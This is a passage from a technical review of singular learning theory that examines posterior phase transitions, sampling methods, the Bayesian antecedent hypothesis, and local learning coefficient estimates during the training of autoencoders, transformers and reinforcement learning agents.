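At a first-order transition, the two phases have different total losses, and at every temperature the losses in between have little weight. The method introduced in *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* therefore controls the total loss directly. It sets a ceiling E on the total loss U and samples from the prior multiplied by (E − U)², with zero weight above the ceiling. It then lowers the ceiling in small steps:

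1. Choose the next ceiling so that reweighting reduces the effective number of particles only to a set fraction, such as 90%.
2. Calculate the average change in the weights, which estimates how much of the weighted prior volume remains.
3. Replace the particles above the new ceiling with copies of particles below it.
4. Move all the particles by gradient-based sampling under the new ceiling.

An older method, nested sampling, uses a hard ceiling and weights all parameters below it by the prior alone. The gradient then doesn't depend on the loss, which makes the method slow in high dimensions. The factor (E − U)² instead gives a gradient that pushes particles away from the ceiling. Combining the volumes from all the steps gives the marginal likelihood and posterior samples.

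On the spike and slab, the new method's average error in log Z was at most about 0.2 in up to 500 dimensions. A harder test was a physical model with 1,600 variables and two equally probable phases. The new method assigned one phase 54% of the probability, close to the correct 50%, using about 11,500 ceilings. The temperature method never found that phase, even with 10,000 temperatures. The new method has to run well past the usual stopping point, because otherwise it can miss the narrow phase.

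It is also less reliable at dividing mass between two equally deep minima. In a ten-dimensional test where each minimum's true share was 50%, its estimates had a spread of 24 percentage points over three runs, compared with 2 for the temperature method. Repeated copying probably lets the shares drift once particles can no longer cross between the minima.

*Quenched Ensemble Sampling* also applied the method to Bayesian networks with two hidden layers of 16 units on five standard classification datasets. The networks had 528 to 1,280 parameters. The new method, the temperature method and the No-U-Turn sampler predicted held-out data almost equally well.

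The search for two peaks in the total loss found no transition in these networks, but it covered only β = 1. Comparing the new method with the temperature method gives evidence about a wider range. Both methods estimated the change in log marginal likelihood when ReLU units replaced tanh units, and their estimates agreed to within 0.6 on every dataset. A transition severe enough to trap the temperature method anywhere between β = 0 and β = 1 would probably have caused a larger disagreement. Milder transitions remain possible, as does a narrow phase that both methods missed.

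### Long-lived states in deep networks

A chain can also appear to have settled when it has not. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) sampled the posteriors of ReLU networks that distinguish pictures of cars and planes, using a low temperature and 2.5 training examples for each unit in a hidden layer. With up to five hidden layers, the training and test errors changed smoothly with depth, roughly as their theory predicted.

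With six or more layers, the chains first settled into a state whose errors matched the theory. Both errors fluctuated around steady values, as if the chains had reached equilibrium, and then suddenly fell. Depending on the sampler, the first state could last for millions of updates. Baglioni and colleagues never saw a chain return to it.

Four samplers that explore parameter space in different ways gave consistent results for both states, which makes an error in one algorithm an unlikely explanation. The drop also became larger when the network's width and the number of examples increased in the same proportion, as expected for a transition that becomes sharp in large systems. The moves in one direction show that the second state is more stable, but they don't measure how the posterior divides its mass between the two.

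The experiment also exposes a weakness in the usual convergence check, which compares independent chains. Two chains still in the first state would give similar results and pass the check, even though neither had converged. Starting some chains from the lower-loss state would be a better test, but researchers can only do this once they have found that state.

The network with eight hidden layers of 200 units, which has 280,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, appears to be the largest in which posterior sampling has revealed two distinct long-lived states. But the control parameter in that example is depth, and the states are known mainly by their errors. Chen and colleagues' autoencoder, with 18 parameters, appears to be the largest network in which sampling has shown two identified phases exchanging most of the posterior mass as n grows. Lavie and colleagues sampled a larger attention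 network and also saw a jump as n changed, but they tracked a single order parameter and did not count the samples in each phase.

### Signs of a transition without a list of phases

For most networks, nobody has a list of phases. The variance of the total loss can still reveal a transition. Multiplied by β², it is called the Bayesian specific heat:

C = β² Var(nL_n).

Within a single phase, log Z falls like −λ log β, and differentiating twice shows that C is close to λ. When the posterior divides its mass between two phases at β = 1, the difference D in their average total loss adds p(1 − p)D² to C, where p is one phase's share of the mass.

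In the earlier numerical example, phases A and B have learning coefficients of 5 and 8 and swap rank at n = 686. As n increases, C rises from 5 to a peak of about 85 near n = 700, then falls to 8. The peak is easy to see and close to where the phases swap rank.

A gradual transition is harder to locate. For the two wells with excess losses w² and 0.01 + w⁴, C peaks at only about 1.6, near n = 330, although the wells hold equal mass at n = 122. The difference in total loss between the wells keeps growing after that, so the peak comes when the quartic well holds only about 14% of the mass. A peak also appears only if the sampler visits both phases, since C equals a single phase's λ if the sampler stays there.

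In *Intrinsic regularization effect in Bayesian nonlinear regression scaled by observed data*, Tokuda, Nagata and Okada (2020) used the specific heat to study how much data is needed to resolve fine structure. Their models describe a curve as a sum of Gaussian bumps, each with its own height, width and position. In one case, the true curve consists of two strongly overlapping bumps, and Bayesian model selection is used to choose between models with zero, one and two bumps.

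The control parameter is κ, the number of observations divided by the variance of the noise. Tokuda and colleagues ran exchange Monte Carlo at κ = 0 and at 399 other values, spaced logarithmically over 20 orders of magnitude. They found that the preferred model switches from a coarse description to the true, finer one at critical values of κ, and related these switches to changes in the specific heat. The critical value also gives the minimum number of observations needed at a given noise level. For example, halving the standard deviation of the noise cuts that number to a quarter.

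These switches are between separate models, and the free energies, not a peak in C, determine where they occur. On a single dataset at β = 1, C also has a random error that does not vanish as n grows. Tokuda and colleagues show that this error vanishes if β decreases in proportion to 1/log n.

In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer proposes treating such variances as response functions, which measure how strongly the posterior reacts to a change in β. Plummer wrongly equates the specific heat, apart from a constant factor, with the penalty in WAIC, a criterion for estimating prediction error. The WAIC penalty is the sum of the variances of the individual data points' log-likelihoods, while the specific heat uses the variance of their sum, which also includes covariances. For a Gaussian with unknown mean, known variance and a nearly flat prior, the WAIC penalty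 is about 1 and the specific heat is 1/2.

In an experiment on a mixture of two Gaussians with 200 data points, Plummer's measure fell smoothly as β rose from 0.25 to 2, with no sign of a transition. But the measure was based on the individual variances, so it doesn't show whether the specific heat has a peak. The individual variances also increase less than the specific heat when two phases compete. For phases A and B at 686 samples, the competition adds about 10 to the sum of the variances if B nearly reproduces the true distribution, compared with 77 for the specific heat.

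Plummer's later paper gives a bound that does not depend on this identification. The average of any quantity f changes with β at a rate of at most the standard deviation of f times the standard deviation of the total log-likelihood. If both standard deviations are small throughout a range of β, the average of f cannot change rapidly there. However, large fluctuations can occur without a rapid change.

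### Sampling around one trained network

Researchers also use posterior sampling to estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC), but they add a penalty proportional to the squared distance from one trained network to keep the sampler near it. Most use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with gradients estimated from small batches of data.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains why this algorithm is poorly suited to finding the whole posterior of a network. The existing proofs of convergence assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minima, and even deep linear networks exceed it. For example, with total loss nw⁴ and step size ε, the gradient step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started whenever w² exceeds 1/(εnβ), and each later overshoot is larger. Samplers that can reject a move avoid this divergence, but they can still get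 stuck in one phase.

Langevin sampling works better locally than the theory can explain. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the exact LLC is known. A version that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter was the most accurate. They found that such samplers can recover useful information about the shape of the loss near a solution, even without a guarantee that they can find the whole posterior.

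An accurate LLC estimate doesn't show which phase holds the posterior mass. At 500 samples, A holds 99% of the combined mass of A and B, but an accurate local estimate around B would still give a λ of about 8, because the penalty keeps the sampler away from A. If researchers know both solutions, they can measure each solution's loss and LLC and put them into the free energy formula. This comparison omits the difference in constant terms and any third phase that nobody has found.

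## The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: do training transitions match posterior transitions?

Sampling around a trained network describes a solution training has already found, but it doesn't explain why training passed through it on the way to others. Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation after training their polygon autoencoder with SGD. The loss levelled off near one polygon, dropped suddenly, and levelled off again near another. These polygons and the phases of the posterior came from the same list of critical points.

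A training run makes a dynamical transition α → β if it is near critical point α at one time and near critical point β later, without encountering another critical point in between. If the posterior also switches from α to β at some sample size, that switch is the Bayesian antecedent of the dynamical transition. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that the dynamical transitions in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents.

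### Why it is not a theorem

There is good reason to expect plateaus and phases to coincide, because both depend on the critical points of the loss. The posterior concentrates around low points of the loss, and gradient descent slows down wherever the gradient is small. But this shared dependence does not determine the order in which either process moves between those points.

Training steps are also distinct from sample size. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples for 4,500 passes in batches of 20, or 225,000 steps, while the posterior for those samples had most of its mass in the 6-gon phase. A run that moves from a 4-gon to the 5-gon is therefore not following a change in the posterior. The hypothesis requires only that the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size, which can be far from 1,000.

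The two scales are easier to compare when training never reuses data. Elliott and colleagues consider an agent that plays B new episodes at each training step. After S steps, B·S episodes have influenced its parameters, so they pair the agent with the posterior for those B·S episodes. However, training can lag far behind the posterior, because the posterior fully incorporates every episode while each training step only moves the parameters a short distance. Elliott and colleagues describe the precise relationship between the posterior and SGD as an open problem and use the posterior to generate predictions to test.

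A region of high loss can also keep a training run from reaching a phase that the posterior favours. Each run follows one path from one starting point, so even if many runs together were distributed like the posterior, a single run could still miss the phase that holds most of the posterior mass.

### Plateaus at known polygons

In their first set of SGD experiments, Chen and colleagues started each run at a 4-gon with a little Gaussian noise added to the weights, so that training would soon pass through high-loss solutions and transitions would be easier to observe. About a quarter of the runs from 30 random seeds had a transition. For the second set, they started 400 runs from random samples of the posterior at n = 100 and trained each for 5,000 passes. In both sets, the loss plateaued at the values of known critical points.

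Most of these are variants of the 4-gon. In their labels, a plus sign marks a constant guess, as in the 5+-gon, and a minus sign marks a corner whose bias is so negative that its output is always zero. The 4+−−, for example, encodes only two of the six inputs and guesses the average for a third. Each unencoded input adds 1/18 to the loss, and each constant guess subtracts 1/144.

Chen and colleagues list four sequences of transitions:

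- 4++−−− → 4+−− → 4−
- 4+−−− → 4−−
- 4++−− → 4+− → 4
- 4++− → 4+ → 5 → 5+

In every transition that starts from a 4-gon, the network encodes one more input and loses one constant guess. This suggests that an input that previously had only a guess gains its own arrow.

They estimated the LLC every 30 passes. It jumped at each drop in the loss, a pattern they call opposing staircases. The size of these jumps is unreliable because a sampler that starts at a solution with high loss can move to one with lower loss within its 500 steps. The estimate is proportional to the average loss of the samples minus the loss at the start, so it can then be negative. Part of a jump may therefore reflect the instability of the earlier plateau rather than its volume.

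Chen and colleagues checked the values at the critical points, using smaller steps for the more degenerate solutions and 10,000 steps per chain. They also discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The resulting estimates still rise in all eight transitions, but the rise is tiny in two of them.

### Looking for the antecedents

To test the hypothesis, Chen and colleagues plotted the free energy of each pair of phases against n and looked for a crossing. Their losses, learning coefficients and prior terms give the following critical sample sizes:

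| Transition | Loss | λ | n_cr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4++−−− → 4+−− | 0.264 → 0.215 | 1.9 → 2.1 | 23 |
| 4+−− → 4− | 0.215 → 0.167 | 2.1 → 3.0 | 94 |
| 4+−−− → 4−− | 0.271 → 0.222 | 1.6 → 1.7 | 14 |
| 4++−− → 4+− | 0.208 → 0.160 | 2.6 → 3.4 | 82 |
| 4+− → 4 | 0.160 → 0.111 | 3.4 → 5.3 | 222 |
| 4++− → 4+ | 0.153 → 0.104 | 4.1 → 5.8 | 190 |
| 4+ → 5 | 0.104 → 0.069 | 5.8 → 7 | 240 |
| 5 → 5+ | 0.069 → 0.062 | 7 → 8.5 | 1,600 |

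The values of λ for the 4-gons are estimates. The table uses the full squared error. Using the stated likelihood instead, which has a factor of one half, would roughly double most of the sample sizes.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all of these transitions appear to have antecedents except possibly 4++−−− → 4+−− and 4+−−− → 4−−, for which they call the analysis inconclusive. The estimated changes in λ for these two are only 0.2 and 0.07, while individual estimates vary by 0.8 to 1.0 between sampling chains. The predicted switches are also at 23 and 14 samples, too few for the large-n formula to be reliable.

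The equation is almost certain to have a solution, whatever the values of λ. In the first seven transitions, the new solution has larger weights, so its prior term is higher by at least 0.5. At n = 1 the logarithm is zero, and this difference outweighs the drop in loss, which is at most 0.05. At large n the drop in loss always outweighs the other terms, so the two free energies must cross in between. The learning coefficients determine only where they cross. If λ fell instead of rising, the crossing would typically be at only a few samples, and a critical reader would dismiss it.

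The definition of an antecedent is also broad, because it counts any swap in rank between two phases, however little posterior mass they hold. For example, the 5+-gon overtakes the 5-gon only when both have almost no mass. Elliott and colleagues state the hypothesis more strictly, requiring the posterior to shift its concentration from one region to the other. By that standard, the transition 5 → 5+ has no antecedent.

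The strict standard is also a problem for the other seven. On the same values, the phases that have the most posterior mass are, in order, 4−−−−, 4−−, 4−, 4, 5 and 6. None of them has a positive bias, but every observed training transition starts or ends at a solution that does. The margins are less than one unit of free energy around 250 samples, so a phase such as 4+ may briefly have the most mass. Still, the experiment doesn't show that training follows the phases with the most posterior mass.

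### The transition that training did not make

The clearest transition in the posterior, from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, did not occur in training. The hypothesis allows this, since it says only that training transitions have counterparts in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition may happen during training but with low probability per step.

The network's formula gives a more specific reason. In the 5-gon, the sixth output is zero for every input, so its bias gets no gradient from any batch of data. A sufficiently short sixth arrow gets none either. Without a gradient, training doesn't bring the unit back into use, even though no barrier surrounds it. If its bias drifted up to zero, the loss could fall smoothly to that of the 5+-gon. The observed transitions from 5 to 5+ presumably happened in runs where the sixth bias was still close to zero. A barrier separates the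 5+-gon from the 6-gon, because a short sixth arrow raises the loss.

Dead units can also explain why training stops at some poor solutions. The first three sequences end at 4−, 4−− and 4, which have no positive biases left and whose unused outputs are all stuck at zero. At n = 1,000, the free energy of the 4− is about 75 higher than that of the 6-gon, or about 16 with the stated likelihood, so its share of the posterior is negligible either way. Training can therefore end at a solution that has almost no posterior probability.

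Noise that acts equally in all directions would let a dead unit drift. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with this kind of noise on a fixed dataset, in the limit where the gradient is very strong relative to the noise. In this limit, the parameters stay on the set of perfect solutions and move randomly along it.

Suppose the loss is x⁴y². Every point on either axis has zero loss, but λ is 1/4 on the y-axis and 1/2 on the rest of the x-axis. The low-loss valley along the x-axis widens towards the origin, and noise and gradient together pull the parameters that way with strength 2/x. Once the parameters reach the origin, they continue along the y-axis and never return. Larsson derived equations of this kind of motion for any analytic loss, in which the parameters move from solutions with higher λ to solutions with lower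 λ.

This is the closest available result to a theorem linking training to learning coefficients, but it concerns moves at constant loss, so it doesn't explain why training would move to a higher λ when doing so improves the fit. Larsson has not proved that the actual process converges to the one the equations describe, and lists a rigorous connection to the large-sample theory as an open problem. The method also doesn't directly cover the noise of ordinary SGD, which comes from differences between batch gradients. That noise is zero in the directions where a dead unit would have to move.

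### What would refute the hypothesis

If we ignore the constant terms and the artefacts near n = 1, any transition that lowers the loss and raises λ has a Bayesian antecedent. Training usually lowers the loss, so the test is mainly whether λ rises. The 18 known solutions of the polygon network form 153 pairs, and in 151 of them the solution with the lower loss also has the higher λ. A process that jumped at random to solutions with lower loss would therefore pass the test about 99% of the time.

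The ordering shows that, under this network's loss function, better solutions nearly always require more precise parameter settings. It is little evidence that training and the posterior select solutions in the same way, because an account of training based on saddle points also predicts falling loss and rising complexity without using a posterior.

A clear counterexample would be a transition in which loss and λ both fall and the constant term does not rise. The old phase would then have higher free energy at every sample size, so no antecedent could exist. Finding one requires a network in which loss and complexity are less closely related than they are here, and estimates of λ accurate enough to show whether it rose or fell. Estimates of the constant terms would also have to include more than the prior, since any failure of the hypothesis could otherwise be attributed to an unknown constant.

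The order of several transitions gives a stronger test. If the constants are equal and training follows the same order as the posterior, the slope ΔL/Δλ must become less negative with each transition. All the observed sequences satisfy this condition, but one only barely, with slopes of −0.0292 for 4++− → 4+ and −0.0286 for 4+ → 5. Raising the estimated λ of the 4+ from 5.76 to 5.78 would reverse their order, and that estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 between chains. Including the prior terms separates the two transitions more clearly, with predicted switches at 190 and 240 samples.

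Predicting which transition comes next would be even more informative. From any plateau, many solutions have lower loss, and the free energy formula ranks them at each n. Comparing this ranking with the solutions that many training runs move to next could show whether training tends to reach the solutions the posterior favors. When training uses each sample only once, we can also compare n_cr with the time of the transition, using the pairing of steps and samples that Elliott and colleagues describe. They make two less specific predictions, that regret should fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC should rise at those drops.

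### Free energy and waiting times

Lakkapragada tested whether differences in free energy predict how long training takes to make a transition. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, according to which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier that the molecules must cross. Lakkapragada replaced the barrier with the difference in free energy between the two states and proposed that

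time between states ∝ exp(β_eff ΔF),

where β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

The main test used networks that learn addition modulo 53 from 40% of the addition table. Lakkapragada trained 500 of them and analysed the 168 that grokked. For each one, Lakkapragada measured the waiting time between memorising the training data and generalising, and used LLC estimates at both points to calculate ΔF. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the waiting time against ΔF had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the hypothesis, but the line explained little of the variation.

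The result is hard to interpret even apart from the weak fit. Lakkapragada defines ΔF as the earlier free energy minus the later one, which is positive when free energy falls, but then states that it is negative, so it is unclear whether larger drops in free energy went with longer or shorter waits. With a positive β_eff, the formula as written also predicts a positive slope. The analysis includes only runs that grokked, which leaves out the longest waits, since some of the other 332 networks might have grokked with more training.

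The second test, on toy superposition networks, was inconclusive. The slope was positive when transitions were identified by smoothing the loss curve and counting only drops of at least 10% of the total decrease, but negative with a cruder method. The waiting times also fell into three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects are partly due to the detection method.

A more basic problem is that the free energy difference between two states doesn't determine how soon a transition happens, which also depends on the barrier between them. Water, for example, can stay liquid above 100 °C even though steam has a lower free energy. In an equilibrium system, the difference fixes the ratio of the forward rate to the backward rate, but both rates can be fast or slow. A failed test would therefore not count against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, and if the test succeeded, we would still have to explain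 why barriers vary with free energy differences. Lakkapragada lists developing a method for estimating the barriers as future work.

### A Bayesian model around each checkpoint

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker connection between training and Bayesian inference. It calls the neighbourhood of a network on its training path the network's local Bayesian model. It uses a Gaussian prior centred on the network's current parameters, which has the same effect as the distance penalty in LLC estimates, and studies how the resulting posterior responds to changes in the data.

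On this reading, the posterior need not make the same transitions as training. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the network partway through training), the local posterior describes which small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged. Measurements of this posterior are justified only if they predict something about the network.

One experiment of this kind used a transformer with 15 million parameters that learned to generate patterns of occupied and empty sites on a 16 × 16 grid. Every training pattern had a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top, and a parameter h between 0.35 and 0.6 controlled how densely the sites were occupied. Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the local posterior responded to changes in h, using only the loss on sites that had to be occupied for such a path to exist. From this, they predicted that patterns with low h would make the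 path rule easier to learn. They then retrained the network on datasets weighted towards low or high h, and it learned the rule faster when the data favoured low h.

There is also a theoretical argument for a local connection. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the degeneracies of the loss affect how easily the parameters spread. In this model, if the process settles into a local steady state, its distribution is effectively a tempered Bayesian posterior for reasonable settings of plain SGD. A run on a long plateau might come close to such a state. But during a sudden drop in the loss, the parameters are still moving in a consistent direction, so the result provides little information about the transition itself.

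The local reading makes weaker assumptions, so its predictions are also weaker. Its prior moves with the network, so the models at two checkpoints are not two phases of one posterior, and we cannot compare them to find a critical sample size. A rise in the estimated LLC between checkpoints means that good parameters have become rarer around the network, but it does not imply that more data would have made the posterior move the same way.

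## Loss and complexity during the training of transformers and reinforcement learning agents

Researchers who study larger networks have no list of phases like the one for the polygon autoencoder, so they track the loss and the estimated LLC during training and look for the pattern the posterior would produce, in which loss falls as complexity rises. Lee and colleagues describe this method as treating the optimiser as an idealised Bayesian learner, using singular learning theory to predict how it should develop, and testing the predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way.

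### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two networks. One is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The other has about 50,000 parameters and learns linear regression in context. Each of its training sequences contains pairs (x, y) with y = t·x plus noise, where t is a hidden vector that changes from one sequence to the next. The network predicts each y from the pairs before it.

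Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the resulting curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. This procedure uses no information about what the network has learned. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
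| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that copy the previous token develop |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer t from the examples |
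| LR3, LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | Becomes less accurate on unusually large inputs |

Each network also had a fifth stage in which they found no significant change. They trained each network with five random seeds. The language model went through the first four stages every time, and the regression model went through all five stages every time.

In the regression model, standard measures of curvature showed only one of the four boundaries, so the LLC curve contains information that they do not. But the stages match changes in behaviour only loosely. For example, the heads that later form the induction circuit start to work together in stage LM2, before their attention patterns measurably change. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a flat slope.

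The LLC can also fall during training, as it does in LM3, LR3 and LR4. During LR3 and LR4, many weights in the network's normalisation layers shrink to zero, which makes the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall, but they consider a full theoretical account an open problem.

LR3 and LR4 fit poorly with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because performance on typical sequences keeps improving while the estimated LLC falls. Such a change has no Bayesian antecedent unless the constant term rises. But these stages don't refute the hypothesis, because the network changes gradually over 280,000 steps and nobody has identified two separate solutions that it moves between.

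### A general solution that gives way to a specialised one

Carroll and colleagues used the same kind of regression task to study one transition in detail. Their transformer had two layers and 2.65 million parameters. They drew the t for each sequence from a fixed list of M vectors, the training tasks, instead of drawing a new t every time.

Two strategies work well on this data. Ridge regression estimates t from the examples as if t were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so it works equally well on new tasks. The specialised strategy averages over the M listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. It has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution but does badly on tasks outside the list.

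The tradeoff between loss and complexity leads to different predictions as M grows:

- When M is small, the specialised solution has both lower loss and a lower LLC, so training should go straight to it.
- At intermediate M, it has lower loss but a higher LLC. Training should approach ridge regression first and specialise later.
- When M is large, specialising improves the loss only slightly and requires a much higher LLC, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

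Carroll and colleagues trained networks for 150,000 steps with M between 1 and 32,768, and one with an unlimited supply of tasks. Loss on new tasks shows which strategy a network is using. For M between 16 and 128, this loss fell towards the value for ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialised. It reached its minimum at 2,570 steps for M = 16 and at 14,700 steps for M = 128. Networks with M of 182 and 256 ended between the two strategies, and those with M of 362 or more ended near ridge regression.

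They also compared the networks' predictions on a common set of sequences throughout training, using principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the predictions varied. As M increased towards the threshold, the networks' paths along these directions bent further towards ridge regression. Because the method can produce curved paths even from random motion, they relied on the agreement between these paths and the loss on new tasks.

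The complexity measurements only partly fit the explanation. In fully trained networks that had specialised, the LLC increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the temporary ridge phase first appears. But it stopped increasing above M = 32, whereas the theory predicts that a longer list of tasks needs a more complex solution. Between M = 32 and M = 128, the turning point moved from 3,180 to 14,700 steps, but measured complexity did not increase. A shrinking loss advantage could also delay the switch, but a rough estimate suggests that this advantage falls by only about a fifth.

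LLC estimates during training were also mixed. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC rose sharply near the turning point, as expected. For larger intermediate values the rise was weaker or absent, possibly because a general decline late in training, like the one in LR3 and LR4, hid it.

The timing rules out a literal reading of the formula. At M = 128, ridge regression's mean squared error is roughly 1 higher than that of the specialised solution, so with unit noise their log-likelihoods differ by about 0.5. If the two learning coefficients differed by 100, the posterior would switch after about 1,500 sequences, or fewer than two training steps. The network began to specialise only after 15 million sequences. For n_cr to be that large, the coefficients would have to differ by about 450,000. Because the sampler used nβ = 30, it would estimate such a difference only if sampling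 around one solution raised the squared error by about 15,000 more than sampling around the other.

The tradeoff may therefore help explain the order of the two solutions, but the number of sequences seen during training can't be the n in the formula. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance and suggest that training follows some unknown principle in which loss and the LLC are central.

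They also point out a direct conflict with the Bayesian account. For any finite M, the specialised solution has lower loss if the network can represent it accurately enough, so the posterior should eventually favour it. But above the threshold in M, the networks never left ridge regression. They may have been too small to represent the specialised solution well, needed more training, or lost their ability to change late in training. Experiments did not settle which explanation is right.

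### The free energy formula with regret

A reinforcement learning agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Because the agent has no correct outputs to predict, Elliott and colleagues extend the theory by replacing loss with regret. The regret of a policy with parameters w is G(w) = R_max − R(w), where R(w) is the policy's expected reward and R_max is the best achievable expected reward.

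They define a posterior over policies as

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w)),

where G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret from n recorded episodes. Treating exp(−cost) as a probability is a standard device in control theory, but here it is a choice, since rewards don't come with a likelihood. Doubling every reward doubles the regret and has the same effect on the posterior as doubling β. The predicted critical number of episodes therefore depends on the units of reward.

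Another difficulty is that the agent's own behaviour generates its data. An old episode comes from an earlier policy, so its result doesn't directly measure the regret of a new one. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting each episode by how much more or less likely the new policy would be to produce it:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_(w_i)(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

Here τ_i is the i-th episode, w_i are the parameters of the agent that produced it, q_w(τ) is the probability of episode τ under policy w, and g(τ) is how far the episode's reward falls short of the best expected reward for its starting position. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so computing it requires only the two policies' action probabilities.

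For a small neighbourhood U of a local minimum w_0 of the regret, they prove that

F_n(U) = n G_n(w_0) + λ log n + smaller terms,

where λ is now the learning coefficient of the regret. The main new assumption is that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. It can fail when luck matters. If the best action pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, its expected reward is 1, and a lucky episode earns more than that. The condition on random fluctuations must also hold, which is not guaranteed at the local minima where an agent might pause. Finally, the policy must be an analytic function of its parameters, which the ReLU units in their experiments violate.

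### A mouse looking for cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on agents that control a mouse in a 13 × 13 grid. Walls fill the border, leaving 11 × 11 open cells. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α, and otherwise it can be in any cell.

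The policy is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, agents typically paused at two suboptimal policies before finding an optimal one. Elliott and colleagues chose this setting because it produced two transitions most often. They estimated the LLC for 25 agents trained from different random seeds. The table gives the regrets of ideal versions of the three policies, averaged over all starting positions and ignoring the time limit.

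| Phase | Behaviour | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

At each transition, regret fell quickly and the LLC rose quickly, as predicted. An agent whose training stopped in phase 2 would head for the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues use this to illustrate how a simple policy with the wrong goal could persist until there is enough data to favour a more complex one.

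In every run, the LLC fell slowly during phase 3 while the policy and its regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The fall resembles a type B transition because complexity decreases while the loss stays the same, but it is gradual, and nobody has measured whether the constant term rises.

The figures allow a stricter test. With equal constants, phase 2 can hold the most posterior mass at some n only if

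G_2/G_1 < (λ_3 − λ_2)/(λ_3 − λ_1),

because otherwise it lies above the straight line between phases 1 and 3 on a plot of regret against λ. The left side is 0.73 and the right side is 0.67. The posterior should therefore jump directly from phase 1 to phase 3, but the agents stayed in phase 2 for a long time. The failure is not decisive, because lowering λ_2 from 126 to just under 110 would reverse the result, and the LLC estimates for phase 2 vary widely.

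The same condition does better at predicting which agents skip phase 2. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of twelve combinations of α and γ. Agents always skipped phase 2 at α = 0.6 or 0.7 with γ = 0.99, and sometimes skipped it at α = 0.7 with γ = 0.98. For ideal policies, these three combinations have the highest values of G_2/G_1, so the formula predicts skipping most strongly there. But a high ratio also means that phase 2 removes little of the regret, so theories without a posterior might predict the same pattern.

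The timing of the first transition does not match the formula. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.98 increases the difference in regret between phases 1 and 2 by about a fifth. If the learning coefficients stay the same, the posterior should switch after about a fifth fewer episodes. But according to the line Elliott and colleagues fitted to their training runs, the transition came about a sixth later, at roughly 990 steps instead of 850.

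### Problems with estimating the LLC during training

All three studies sampled the posterior only around individual networks, with a penalty that kept the sampler nearby, so they did not measure how much posterior mass any region holds.

The estimates are also least well founded during the transitions themselves, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is usually not at one. A simple case shows what the estimator measures there. Suppose the penalty is k/2 times the squared distance from the checkpoint. A direction in which the loss is quadratic with second derivative h adds

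½ · nβh / (nβh + k)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ if h is much larger than k/(nβ), and close to zero if h is much smaller. A direction in which the loss has slope b but no curvature contributes −(nβb)²/k, because the sampler can move downhill. The estimate therefore approximately counts steep-sided directions and subtracts an amount that depends on the slope. Part of a rise in the LLC can come from the slope becoming smaller as training reaches a plateau.

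A stronger penalty makes estimates more stable but raises the curvature a direction needs to count toward the estimate. The ratio k/(nβ) was 0.2 for the gridworld agents and about 0.0003 for Carroll and colleagues' transformers. Their losses have different units, so neither setting is necessarily wrong, but absolute LLC values can't be compared between the studies. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a sufficiently strong penalty, but they consider it an open problem why the estimator works away from minima. They suggest that it may measure the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current parameters.

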